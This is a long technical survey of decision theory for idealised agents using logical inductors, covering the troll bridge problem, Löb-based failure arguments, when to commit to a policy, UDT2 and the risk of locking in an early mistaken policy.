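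*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) originally claimed that a superintelligent AI could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and claimed only that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster. Such an overlap occurs when, for example, two parties together claim a little more than there is to share.

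*Who's afraid of acausal trades* (March 2026) discusses acausal trade, in which parties that can't interact each do what the other would want because they expect the other to do the same. A commenter on the post argued that updateless policy selection is the best way to exploit coordination that already exists, for example among one agent's possible selves, but that it can't create coordination between agents that had not previously thought about each other. To create it, an agent has to start responding to some new computation, which is a logical update.

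The commenter suggested that this computation could be a contract, a program that several agents let influence their policies. Agents would choose a contract because it fits their values, without knowing the consequences of following it. Once they had signed, the contract could updatelessly choose a policy for all of them. That policy could depend on who had signed, which would give each agent some influence over the others.

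## The troll bridge problem

Demski wrote that policy selection solves "most problems", but he was fairly sure that it fails on the troll bridge problem, which has no rival player. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses during an exploration step, and otherwise does nothing.

| | exploration_n is false | exploration_n is true |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | 10 | 0 |
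| Agent stays | 5 | 5 |

An agent that crosses on purpose always gets 10, so that is the best choice. Suppose the agent explores 1% of the time, and half of the policies it draws at random cross. It averages about 9.93 if it otherwise always crosses and about 4.98 if it otherwise always stays.

### A bad start that exploration confirms

The agent can fail just by starting with the wrong belief. Suppose the early market values crossing at 3. The agent picks a policy that stays, so it crosses only when exploration selects a policy that crosses. The troll destroys the bridge every time, and the market's estimate falls from 3 towards 0. In the choice between $5 and $10, exploration bankrupted the trader that had pushed down the price of the better option. Here, a trader that pushes down the price of crossing profits from exploration, because every bet that crossing yields 0 wins. The low estimate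 is accurate, since an agent that crosses only when it explores does get 0 for crossing.

If the market starts by valuing crossing at 7, the agent crosses and gets 10 on nearly every problem. The average payoff from crossing settles near 9.95, and the agent keeps crossing. So far, the outcome depends on the starting belief, as it does for a typical reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards without proving anything about itself.

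Demski did not think this was the real difficulty. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he gave two tests for a genuine troll bridge. The agent must be unable to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could simply cross and be fine. If a troll punished every crossing not supported by a record of safe crossings, no learner would get across, but none could have done anything differently, so the case would fail the second test.

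### A proof that stops a willing agent

The second way of failing passes both tests. Demski credited the ideas mainly to "Sam". His later write-up, *Troll Bridge*, which had appeared by September 2019, credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat, who had also discussed the 5-and-10 problem with Garrabrant. The original example was abstract, with no troll. Eisenstat used it against the idea that comparing the lengths of proofs shows what would happen if an agent acted differently.

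The argument uses Löb's theorem, as does the proof that two FairBots cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is the statement "if the agent crosses at problem n, it gets 0". Demski sketches the argument as follows.

1. Suppose the deductive process has proved S by step f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's program allows only two reasons for crossing. Either exploration_n is true, or best_n returned "cross".
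4. The early market has the proof of S, so it should value crossing at about 0 and staying at 5, and best_n should stay. *This is where the argument relies on the inductor's approximate consistency.* The prices at step f(n) must nearly agree with what the deductive process has proved, which requires n to be large enough.
5. So exploration_n is true, the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
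6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets 0. That is S. So for large enough n, a proof of S by step f(n) would make S true.
7. The agent's own axioms are strong enough for all of this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove S for every large enough n.
8. The early market can tell whether n is large enough by checking how close its prices are to consistent. *This relies on approximate consistency again.* Once n is large enough, the market values crossing at about 0, and the agent stays except when it explores.

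Step 4 can fail when n is small. If the agent crosses only when it explores, the price of "the agent crosses" might be 0.5%. Suppose the deductive process has refuted "the agent crosses and gets 10", but the market still prices that statement at 0.3%. The conditional probability of getting 10 is then 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so the market values crossing at 6 and the agent crosses on purpose. Step 4 holds only once that statement's price is below 0.25%, which will happen eventually, though there is no theorem about when.

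The argument does not depend on the agent's starting beliefs. Even if the market initially assigns a high value to crossing and the agent crosses safely many times, the market can still reach the proof. From then on, S is true, because an agent that believes S crosses only when it explores.

### Why a slower f only delays the failure

A slower f helps in counterfactual mugging because the digit gets harder to compute as n grows, so the early market's prices can leave it uncertain for every n. But the bridge argument, if it works, needs only a single proof to cover every large enough n. Suppose the proof appears at step 1,000. With f(n) = log2 n, the agent reaches it when n is 2^1,000, or about 10^301, and with f(n) = log2(log2 n), when n is 2^(2^1,000). Demski concluded that any f that keeps growing eventually reaches the proof. If f stopped growing at 999, the agent would never reach it,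 but would then choose every later policy with the prices of step 999.

The sketch has a gap when f grows very slowly. It supposes that a statement about problem n has been proved by step f(n), but if f grows like log2(log2 n), f(n) steps are too few to write n down. The argument would have to use statements about an unknown problem x, as the algorithm does, and Demski did not rewrite it that way.

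### A trader who wants to cross

Demski said that he had not checked the sketch in detail. Christiano wrote that he didn't believe the argument, though he had not thought about it carefully, and warned that "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem both need to be handled very carefully. The theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length, while step 1 of the sketch supposes a proof that arrives by step f(n). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, introduced a version for reasoners with limited resources. Demski's sketch applies the theorem without working out any such limits.

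Christiano suggested a test case in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. If a proof of S arrived, this trader would keep buying shares that pay if the agent crosses and gets 10. If it could keep their price high, the agent would cross on purpose and get 10. Step 4 would then be false, so the axioms could not prove that if S is provable, then S is true, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

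Demski replied that the answer depends on how proved statements move prices. In one version of logical induction, a statement's price jumps to 100% as soon as the deductive process proves it. If the deductive process started proving that crossing is bad, the wealthy trader would be out of the market at once, which supports step 4. In the ordinary version, the price moves towards 100% quickly but not instantly. Demski would have been surprised if the result were much different, but he could see how the difference between versions might block the proof. He agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly.

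### Capping the size of a bet

*Passing Troll Bridge* (February 2018) addresses Christiano's question. It concerns the one-stage agent with exploration, not policy selection, and uses payoffs of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. Its author agreed that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a statement is proved, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross.

The author also found a previously unnoticed reason why the ordinary inductor appears to let the agent fail. The standard construction limits a trader's orders by how much they could lose. Once a statement is proved, buying it can't lose money, so the limit disappears. A trader with very little money can wait for the proof of S and then order the largest number of shares it can write down. That number grows double-exponentially with the step, so the order is far larger than that of a trader with 90% of the wealth.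 The market then assigns S a high probability, as step 4 requires.

This loophole also affects the 5-and-10 problem. If a proof appeared that taking the $10 pays $10, a poor trader could bet enough on it to outweigh the wealthy trader that was holding the price down. According to the post, this invalidates the argument that different logical inductors may settle on different options. Its author strongly suspected that any given inductor could settle on either the $5 or the $10, depending on the order in which proofs appear. If so, logical inductors may have the same problem with spurious counterfactuals as agents that act on proofs.

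To get the agent across the bridge, the author limited how many shares a trader can move in one step. The limit is the trader's budget plus its worst-case winnings so far. The new market includes a trader called the enforcer, which buys shares that pay if the agent crosses safely. It starts buying when their conditional price falls below 51 cents and has spent its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. While it has money left, the market's value for crossing is above 0.505. From some step on, the market's value for staying is within 0.005 of 0.5, so if the enforcer becomes active after that step, the agent crosses except when it explores.

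The other traders can defeat the enforcer only if their combined bets are larger than it can match. To push the price down, they have to sell shares to the enforcer for at most 51 cents each. When the agent crosses safely, each share pays $1, so the enforcer gains at least 49 cents. When an exploratory crossing destroys the bridge, it loses at most 51 cents. If exploration is rare, the enforcer wins nearly every bet, so with a large enough starting budget it should always be able to match the other traders' bets.

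The author did not prove this last step but was "extremely confident" of it. The step resembles the gambler's ruin theorems about players who keep making unfavourable bets. The argument also assumes that the way news of outcomes arrives is not biased against crossing. If the deductive process reported explosions promptly and safe crossings very late, the enforcer could run out of money. The assumption holds if the agent observes its payoff right after each choice.

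A comment on the post related this to Löb's theorem. With the cap in place, even a proof that crossing destroys the bridge might not lead the market to give that claim a high probability. The agent can then no longer show that a proof of S would imply S, so step 6 fails and the proof of S does not go through.

The capped market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on settled statements whose prices lag behind their proofs. The author claimed that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds, because the traders in those proofs either stay within their budgets already or can be changed to do so. But the author called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected the right one to drop exploration entirely.

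Demski objected to this kind of escape in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Traders can make a risk-free profit by tightening the link between prices and proofs, so every principle about good beliefs favours a tighter link. But in this problem, a tighter link makes the agent do worse. He thought loosening it for this one case would be unprincipled unless someone found an independent reason to do so.

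### Demski's later account

*Troll Bridge* claims that the argument defeats logical inductors. When the one-stage agent with exploration faces a sequence of such bridges, it may cross for a long time, reliably getting the full payoff, before it finds the proof and stops. Demski left out the proof for this case because it is more complicated, and he did not discuss the capped market there.

He gave a fuller argument for an agent with ideal probabilities, which assign 0 to anything refutable. The agent picks the action with the highest conditional expected utility, except that it follows the chicken rule and crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying 0 and an explosion −10. The same reasoning makes the agent certain that crossing would destroy the bridge. Even if an explosion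 were worth −0.000001, the agent would still stay and give up the 10.

Demski connected this rule to exploration through a series of small changes. An agent can take an action when it proves that it won't, when it assigns the action probability 0, when it assigns the action a probability below ε, or at random with probability ε. All four rules keep the agent from being certain of its own choice, and the troll punishes agents for using this safeguard. Dropping it would bring back spurious counterfactuals, which are much more common than trolls.

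### Whether refusing is a mistake

One commenter thought refusing to cross was sane for an agent that acts only on proofs. In this version of the problem, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent. To cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent, so the troll would destroy the bridge.

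Demski agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological, but he compared it to a bad habit in chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice will fail. The move looks bad only because the player has assumed that making it is a sign of incompetence. Demski later conceded that refusing to cross might be reasonable for an agent that needs proofs, since it can never know that crossing is safe. He did not concede this for an agent that uses probabilities, which could treat crossing as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to be certain of disaster.

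Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking about the bridge before it reached the proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski saw the first option as a partly updateless agent with the usual difficulty: the agent would have to stop early because the proof is short, but its beliefs need time to become reasonable. He thought the second option could leave the agent worse off than remembering. For example, Omega might reward one action and punish all others, but only for agents that have realised this. An agent that worked this out and then forgot it would no longer know which action to take, and Omega would still punish it.

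Others have questioned whether an agent should have to pass this test. *Musings on Exploration* argues that the troll attacks the ability to run randomised trials. Learning about causes depends heavily on such trials, so one shouldn't necessarily demand the best result. A person might also learn never to cross a bridge that exploded whenever they felt like trying something unusual. This is a good defence of an agent that starts out pessimistic and learns only from explosions, but a weaker defence of one that has crossed safely thousands of times and stops because of a proof. Demski also thought the problem might be too hard. Trolls were not high among his practical worries, and he used the example to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

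### Valuing an action without conditioning on it

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looked for a way for the agent to cross the bridge while still assigning probability 1 to every proved statement. He separated two quantities that policy selection treats as one. The first is the conditional expected utility of crossing, which must fall to −10 if the agent proves that crossing yields −10. The second is a counterfactual estimate of what crossing would yield, which the agent does not calculate from its conditional probabilities.

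Suppose both estimates start at 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If the agent found a proof that crossing yields −10, the conditional estimate would fall sharply, but the counterfactual estimate could stay at 10. The agent would then cross on purpose and get 10. This blocks the proof that the agent crosses only for a bad reason, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The agent therefore never finds a proof that crossing yields −10, and the conditional estimate stays at 10 too. The two estimates would differ only if the agent found such a proof.

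Demski needed counterfactual and conditional estimates to agree in practice because he had argued that any agent for which they differ is open to a Dutch book. Eisenstat had presented the troll bridge as a reason to allow counterfactual estimates much more freedom, and for some time he favoured a theory that did so. Demski's argument eventually persuaded him that counterfactual estimates should match conditional ones more closely.

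A troll could respond by destroying the bridge whenever the two estimates differ. Demski thought this would make the problem uninteresting, because the troll would punish every agent that does not decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide that way never cross.

Demski did not know how to make the two estimates agree in real situations without forcing them to agree in hypothetical ones. One idea was a new kind of conditional bet whose price does not have to follow a proof that the condition implies the outcome. This would mean giving up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio of two prices. He had not built such a system when he wrote the 2021 post. Such a system would also not be updateless, so an agent using it would still need something else for counterfactual mugging.

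## How early to commit

All of these results depend on the function f, which sets the step at which the agent chooses its policy. Each problem requires its own condition on f. These conditions rest on sketched arguments about behaviour in the limit, and nobody has proved any of them.

| Problem | Condition on f(n) | Result if the agent commits too late |
|---|---|---|
| $5 or $10 | It must grow without limit, at any speed | No loss |
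| Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin | Below the step at which the market can predict the coin | The agent refuses whenever Omega asks |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | Well below g(n), the step at which the predictor stops | The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |
| Planting flowers | Below the step at which the market infers that the agent exists | The agent won't plant, so its creator never runs it |
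| Blackmail letter | Below the step at which the letter reaches the market | The agent commits to paying |
| Chicken and similar games | Below the other player's commitment time | The other player sets the terms |
| Troll bridge | No growing f works | The agent stops crossing once the market finds the proof |

In most rows, the step has an upper limit because the agent has to commit before some fact reaches the market. The market must always have run long enough to rank policies sensibly, which sets the lower limit. Demski thought the main problem with policy selection was that it gives no guidance on choosing a step between the two limits.

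An agent that uses one f for everything must also keep f below the lowest upper limit among the problems it might face. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings and weak predictors at the start and choose a response as soon as it detected one. Demski replied that the beliefs of the first market states would not be good enough to detect these problems or choose a response.

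### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a market's prices can rank policies sensibly from step 100 and predict a particular logical coin from step 500. These numbers are invented, since the logical induction criterion doesn't specify when either happens. In counterfactual mugging with this coin, the agent should commit to a policy between steps 100 and 500.

| f(n) | Commitment step at n = 1,000,000 | f(n) reaches 100 at | f(n) reaches 500 at |
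|---|---|---|---|
| log2 n | 19 | n = 2^100, about 10^30 | n = 2^500, about 10^150 |
| Cube root of n | 100 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 125,000,000 |
| Square root of n | 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 250,000 |

At n = 1,000,000, the square-root agent commits when the market prices already reflect the coin's outcome, so it refuses to pay. The log2 agent commits at step 19, when the outcome is still uncertain. On the numbers above, its prices can't yet show that paying is the better policy, so whether it pays is a matter of luck until n is near 10^30. The cube-root agent commits at step 100 and pays because its prices show that paying is better. But only someone who knew when the prices would start to show this, and when they would reveal the coin, would have thought to pick the cube root.

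The square-root agent does well for n between 10,000 and 250,000, and the log2 agent for n between about 10^30 and 10^150. The market can predict this coin after 500 steps whatever n is, and both agents eventually commit later than that. If the coins get harder as n grows, a slow enough f can stay below the number of steps the market needs for all large n. For example, if the market can predict the coin for problem n only after n^(1/4) steps, the square root and the cube root of n both grow too fast, but the log2 agent does well from about 10^30 onwards. An agent that knew how many steps the market needs could use n^(1/5) and do well from 10^10 onwards.

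There is no slowest schedule. The logarithm of log2 n grows more slowly than log2 n, and the iterated logarithm, the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or below, grows more slowly than any fixed number of nested logarithms. The iterated logarithm of 1,000,000 is 5. Demski later said he could accept a theory with an adjustable setting if choosing it were like a contest to name the largest number, but he found it a problem that too slow a function makes the agent worse off.

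Slowing f down also makes the agent take odder possibilities seriously. Suppose the early market has not yet worked out that 91 is 7 × 13 and gives "91 is prime" a price of 50%. Omega will pay $10,000 if 91 is prime, but only to agents that would pay $100 if it isn't. The agent commits to paying, although few people would want an AI to give up money for the sake of a world in which 91 is prime. Demski considered this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays for easier coins has to accept "crazier possibilities".

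Committing early does much less harm when the policy can use the late market's probabilities. To bet on a digit of pi, for example, the early market only has to select the rule of betting on whichever value the late market gives a probability close to 1.

### No natural place to stop

If the coin is a digit of pi, we can at least say that the agent should commit when the market's prices reflect how the game works but not what the digit is. There is no such clear point when the coin depends on whether a large number is prime, and Demski asked how many primality tests the agent should run before deciding whether to take the gamble.

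Suppose Omega again picks a random number near 10^50, but now offers $1,000 if the number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. Paying breaks even when the price of "the number is prime" is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. As long as the number keeps passing tests, the price rises as follows.

| Tests passed so far | Price of "the number is prime" | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87% | −$90 |
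| No prime factor below 100 | 7.2% | −$21 |
| No prime factor below 10,000 | 14.3% | $57 |
| No prime factor below 1,000,000 | 21.4% | $135 |
| Fermat's test | Near 100% | Nearly $1,000 |

An agent that stops testing after the 25 primes below 100 refuses, while one that continues through the 1,229 primes below 10,000 pays. The problem gives no reason to treat either stopping point as the right one. Each test is ordinary arithmetic of the kind an agent needs to understand the offer, but it also gives the agent partial knowledge of how the coin landed.

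The step number doesn't settle the matter either. Fermat's test checks whether 2 to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, as it does for every odd prime N. For a number near 10^50 this takes about 170 multiplications, while trying every prime below 1,000,000 takes 78,498 divisions. A market with a trader that uses Fermat's test may therefore have the answer at a step when another market, with its traders in a different order, has reached only 7.2%. Both markets can be logical inductors, and two agents using them would decide differently even with the same f.

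### The earliest sensible step

Demski ended his proposal by asking whether one could say anything formal about the best time to commit. He expected that one could, but he did not expect to find a principled way of avoiding both dangers.

One candidate rule is to commit at the first step when the market's prices are sensible. An agent can't calculate this step in general, because no program can certify in advance when prices will have settled.

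The rule also assumes that the prices the agent needs become sensible before the prices it should ignore. Market prices might predict the coin by step 200 but not reflect until step 300 that Omega rewards agents that would pay. In that case no choice of f will help, because any prices that reflect the reward also predict the coin.

### Deciding how long to think

Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, proposed in January 2011 that an agent should treat the time it spends deciding as part of the decision. He called the theory UDT2 and described it in an email that he later reposted under the title *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He started from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two updateless agents. A has 10^100 computation steps to decide, and B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of cooperating or defecting, B is likely to simulate A. B then treats A's choice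 as settled and defects.

Dai thought A should replace itself early with a program K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turned themselves into K within a time limit. If B later proves that A has become K, it can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. Becoming K is then B's best choice, even though B has simulated A.

To find this move, an agent has to choose among programs it could become and consider what happens if it takes longer to choose. Dai imagined a module that runs continuously and keeps improving its estimates of mathematical statements. At regular intervals, the agent interrupts the module and asks, for every program T, what would follow if it became T at that moment. The agent then becomes the T with the highest expected utility. One of these programs is "let the module run for another period and ask again", so the agent keeps thinking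 for as long as that seems to have the highest expected utility.

In 2010 Dai described two variants of Newcomb's problem in which the payoff depends on how long the agent deliberates as well as on what it chooses. In one, the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and expects it to take one box only if the simulation has announced that choice by then. The agent has 10^200 steps available, but if it uses more than 10^100 of them, the opaque box will be empty. In the other, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and spends 10^100 steps predicting which one it will choose. Omega leaves that box empty and puts $1,000,000 in every other box, so the agent gets nothing if Omega predicts its choice correctly. The agent has 10^50 more steps than Omega.

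An agent that commits early could in principle do well in both. In the variant with a million boxes, it can commit to choosing a box using a late price that Omega couldn't foresee. If the extra 10^50 steps are enough to produce such a price, the agent picks the empty box once in a million tries and averages $999,999.

Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes policy selection as similar to UDT2. Policy selection has a fixed, short time for choosing a policy, but the policy can be to wait, so the agent can in effect decide how long to think, as in UDT2. Both designs need early beliefs good enough to keep the agent from committing too quickly. These beliefs don't have to be accurate, but they should at least reflect how poor they are, and logical induction doesn't guarantee that they will.

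Frequent interruptions make this requirement stricter. Suppose each interruption carries an independent 5% chance that errors in the prices make some bad program look better than waiting. The agent then has a 36% chance of getting through 20 interruptions without committing to a bad program. With a fixed f, it would face the risk only once.

Demski's ideal is a set of early beliefs that already covers everything later computation might reveal, so that a policy chosen with them reacts well to each result. He wrote that nobody had found beliefs like these. Dai was not very happy with UDT2 when he reposted the email.

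Demski later hoped for a version without an arbitrary cutoff, and another researcher suggested that the agent might be able to choose any finite cutoff as it goes along. Demski listed several ways to do this. The agent could name a time limit, or name a time by which it will name one. It could also name an ordinal, a type of number that extends the counting numbers past infinity, and then name a smaller one at every step until it reaches zero. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω. An agent that starts at ω + 5 can think for five steps before it reaches ω. It must then name a whole number, such as 1,000, and count down from there. Every such countdown ends, but the starting ordinal doesn't limit how long it takes. Demski wanted to judge these schemes by whether they help an agent bound its regret, the amount by which it falls short of what it could have earned.

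He also sketched a way for an agent to learn when to decide early. The agent spends the first part of its thinking time on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same kind, trying to do well on each one separately. It may notice that deciding early helps when someone else is reading its code. If it notices this only after the predictor has finished, its best option is probably to take both boxes.

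### Several early stages

Richard Ngo, commenting on Demski's proposal, suggested adding another stage. The agent would run the inductor to step f(f(n)) and use those prices to decide how to use the market state at step f(n), which would then determine how to act on the market state at step n. With f(n) = log2 n and n = 1,000,000, the steps are 4, 19 and 1,000,000. If a coin takes 10 steps to compute, the market's prices reflect its outcome at step 19 but not at step 4. At step 4, the agent could therefore require any rule it picks at step 19 to include paying Omega, but only if it can already tell that paying is the better policy.

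Demski replied that it would be better in principle to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. He said that an AI that is too updateless can give up control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much can miss out on cooperation across the multiverse through superrationality. In superrational cooperation, each party cooperates because it expects others who reason the same way to cooperate too.

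Soto agreed that more stages seem better than one, and said that he and Demski had tried something similar. But each added stage only moves the trade-off, since the agent gets more protection from information it would be better off ignoring while a very early market makes more silly decisions. In Soto's view, the general problem can't be solved, because "the chaos of a too-early market state" means too little updating, and knowing things one should be updateless about means too much. An agent that knew exactly which information to use would either have thought about it for a long time, and so have updated, or have started with the right prior by luck. He concluded that one has to study human priors and the problems agents actually face, rather than look for a general theorem.

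Another idea is to plan for the results of computations as for any other observation. Diffractor (2024), in another *UDT1.01* post, distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can work out a response in advance, from unplanned ones. To compare plans, the agent needs numbers such as each plan's expected utility, and these are unplanned observations that affect what it does. If its plan also covers how to respond to them, the plan gets much bigger, and comparing the bigger plans produces more unplanned numbers. Even with only five binary observations, an agent has 2^5 = 32 situations to plan for, and a full description of how its environment might respond takes about 2^32 numbers, or over four billion.

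### Information that the predictor holds fixed

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* explains why an agent can't just learn everything first and then decide which information to use. If the agent's way of deciding depends on everything it has learned, others can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has already chosen updatelessness. Soto describes the choice of what to update on as a "free parameter" that remained in the framework he built with Demski.

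The discussion of universal inductors, the logical inductors that receive no theorems, settles this question for some information. The argument uses a counterfactual mugging with small stakes on a bit Y. If Y is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid $1 had Y been 0. If Y is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. The agent may first look at another bit, X, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y matches X three times out of four.

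An agent that always pays averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that looks at X can do better.

- If X is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, so the agent adopts a policy of paying.
- If X is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it adopts a policy of refusing and gets nothing.

Its average is therefore 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625.

The general argument adapts a standard proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff, but here the agent chooses between policies for the rest of the problem instead of between actions. Let V(π, x) be the expected payoff of policy π when X turns out to be x. The average over x of the highest V(π, x) is at least as large as the highest average that any single policy achieves, because an agent that can choose a separate policy for each x could still choose the same one every time. An agent should therefore learn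 as much as it can of this kind of information before it commits.

The argument assumes that the payoff depends only on Y and on the policy the agent chose for the actual value of X. So when Omega asks what the agent would have done had Y been 0, it must keep X at its actual value. If Omega instead reasons that X would also have been 0, the agent that looks at X first refuses to pay in both cases and gets nothing. When X is 0, paying is again worth −$0.25, so it refuses. When X is 1, its reward depends on what it would have done had X been 0. It would have refused, so paying now gains it nothing.

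| | Omega leaves X unchanged | Omega sets X to 0 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Looks at X, then picks a policy | $0.625 | $0 |
| Picks the best rule for using X before looking | $0.625 | $0.625 |

The best rule to choose in advance is "pay only if X is 1" when Omega leaves X unchanged, and "pay only if X is 0" when Omega sets X to 0. An agent that chooses this way never does worse than the others, but it has to know how Omega reasons and compare every rule for using X. With many bits there are far too many rules to compare, so an agent benefits from updating on the bits Omega leaves unchanged.

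This suggests running the market for as long as it learns only facts that Omega would hold fixed, and committing to a policy before it learns anything else. Suppose the coin depends on whether a large number is prime. If Omega holds fixed that the number has no prime factor below 100, even when imagining that the number is composite, then the agent can safely use that fact.

The rule helps only an agent that knows what its predictor holds fixed. A market also doesn't learn facts in that order, so it may predict the coin before it learns a harmless fact that would have improved the agent's choice. The proof uses ordinary probability distributions, so it doesn't quite apply to logical inductors, whose prices need not be consistent at any finite step. The proof also doesn't cover information about another player whose behaviour depends on whether the agent looks, as in Chicken.

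According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Diffractor had unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. The results assume there isn't too much information that would harm an agent to learn. Soto compared such information to the traps an agent can fall into while exploring. He thought an agent might notice that some kinds of facts are usually safe to learn, but he was unsure how many agents would start with priors that let them notice this before committing.

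## What happens when the early market is wrong

An agent that commits before its prices are sensible can keep following a bad policy long after its prices favor a better one, a problem called lock-in. Early prices depend mostly on how much money each trader starts with. In the construction of Garrabrant and colleagues, traders near the top of the list get more weight, and the designer may list them in any order. Two agents with differently ordered lists can therefore commit to different policies on the same problem. The theorems about accurate prices don't rule this out, because they hold only in the limit and allow any prices at, say, step 19.

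### One rich trader

Suppose that in every problem the agent bets on whether a digit of pi is odd or even. The early market can't predict the digit, but the late market can. A correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. The agent can choose between two policies. "Follow" bets on whichever parity the late market favours and earns almost $100 on average. "Even" always bets on even and earns $50 on average.

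One trader starts with 90% of the wealth. It correctly thinks that "even" wins half the time, but wrongly thinks that "follow" wins only 30% of the time. The other traders are right about both. In this simplified model, each early price is the average of the traders' estimates, weighted by wealth, and each trader's wealth changes in proportion to the probability it gave to the result. Real inductors find their prices by a more complicated search that also depends on the traders' wealth.

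The early market values "follow" at 0.9 × $30 + 0.1 × $100 = $37 and "even" at $50, so the agent commits to "even". At step 1,000,000, the late market may give a 99% probability that the digit is odd, but the agent still bets on even because its policy doesn't depend on the late market's price. If it had committed to "follow", it would have used that price and won $100.

The rich trader loses nothing while the agent follows "even", because its bets about "follow" are void. They count only when exploration draws "follow".

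| Trials of "follow" | Rich trader's share of the wealth | Early value of "follow" | Agent commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $37 | "even" |
| 1 | 73% | $49 | "even" |
| 2 | 45% | $69 | "follow" |
| 3 | 20% | $86 | "follow" |

Two trials are enough to correct the mistake for later problems. (If the trader had overrated "even" instead, the agent would have followed that policy, the trader would have lost money over time, and the market would have corrected the error without exploration.) But exploration doesn't help with the current problem, because the agent cares only about U(n) when it faces problem n, and it places its bet before it could learn that "follow" was better.

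The correction can also take an extremely long time. The deductive process can't output the result of "follow" on problem n until it has reproduced the market state at step n. With f(n) = log2 n, the agent commits on problem 1,000,000 at step 19, when its market can contain results for at most about the first 19 problems. If the agent explores 1% of the time and half of those explorations are "follow", the chance of two or more trials of "follow" among those 19 problems is about 0.4%. A trial on problem 1,000,000 itself first affects the agent's choice on problem 2^1,000,000, a number with about 301,000 digits.

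In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argued that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments. One of his reasons was trapped priors, which are starting beliefs that keep an agent from ever taking in the evidence against them.

### Whether the agent can choose to wait

The main defence of early commitment is that waiting is itself a policy the agent can commit to. Demski claims that deciding earlier is always better, provided that one of the options is to decide later. In the example above, "follow" is a simple policy of waiting, since it leaves the choice to the late market. A more general one is "run the inductor to step 1,000 and choose again".

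Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024) sketches an argument that logical inductors come to value waiting. Suppose the early market values policies A and B at $50 each, but expects that by step 1,000 it will know that one of them is worth $80 and the other $20. Choosing now has an expected value of $50, while waiting has an expected value of $80. In general, the later market's highest estimate is at least as high as its estimate for either policy, so the early market should expect at least as much from choosing later as from choosing either policy now. This assumes that the early market's value for each policy equals its expectation of the policy's later value, which is true of a logical inductor in the limit.

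The argument assumes that the value of committing to A now is no higher than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to A if it waits. The post calls this the argument's most critical and dubious assumption. It fails in Agent Simulates Predictor. Committing at step 19 to take only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000, but if the agent waits until step 1,000,000, the weak predictor leaves the box empty and the later market values taking only that box at $0. The assumption also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be predictably wrong.

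An agent can also fail to wait when waiting is best. The rich trader in the example made the agent reject "follow" by underpricing it, and it could do the same to any policy of waiting. To avoid this, early beliefs would have to account for their own unreliability, as Demski required. An inductor can express such a belief because it prices statements about its own later prices, such as "the value of 'follow' will rise by more than $30 by step 1,000". In the example, a market that accounted for its own unreliability would give that statement a high price.

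No known inductor guarantees this. The theorems that connect current prices with later ones are also limit theorems, so the market's early estimates of its own reliability can be as bad as its estimates of the policies. A trader that bets on waiting will eventually grow rich if waiting stays profitable, but it may start with almost nothing. A designer could list such a trader first and give it most of the money, but the agent would then also wait in Agent Simulates Predictor and end up with $1,000, like the one-stage agent.

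Waiting has another difficulty when the agent expects to learn mathematics. An agent that is updateless only about ordinary observations can hand control to a simple rule that it understands. But an agent at step 19 can't list every result that its later computations might produce, so it has to judge and hand control to a more capable program whose reasoning it can't follow.

### One policy for several decisions

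Each problem so far has contained a single choice. To test whether policy selection is reflectively consistent, we need a problem in which the agent acts several times and could replace its own program between actions. The sequence U(1), U(2), U(3), ... isn't such a problem, because the agent doesn't try to do well across the whole sequence.

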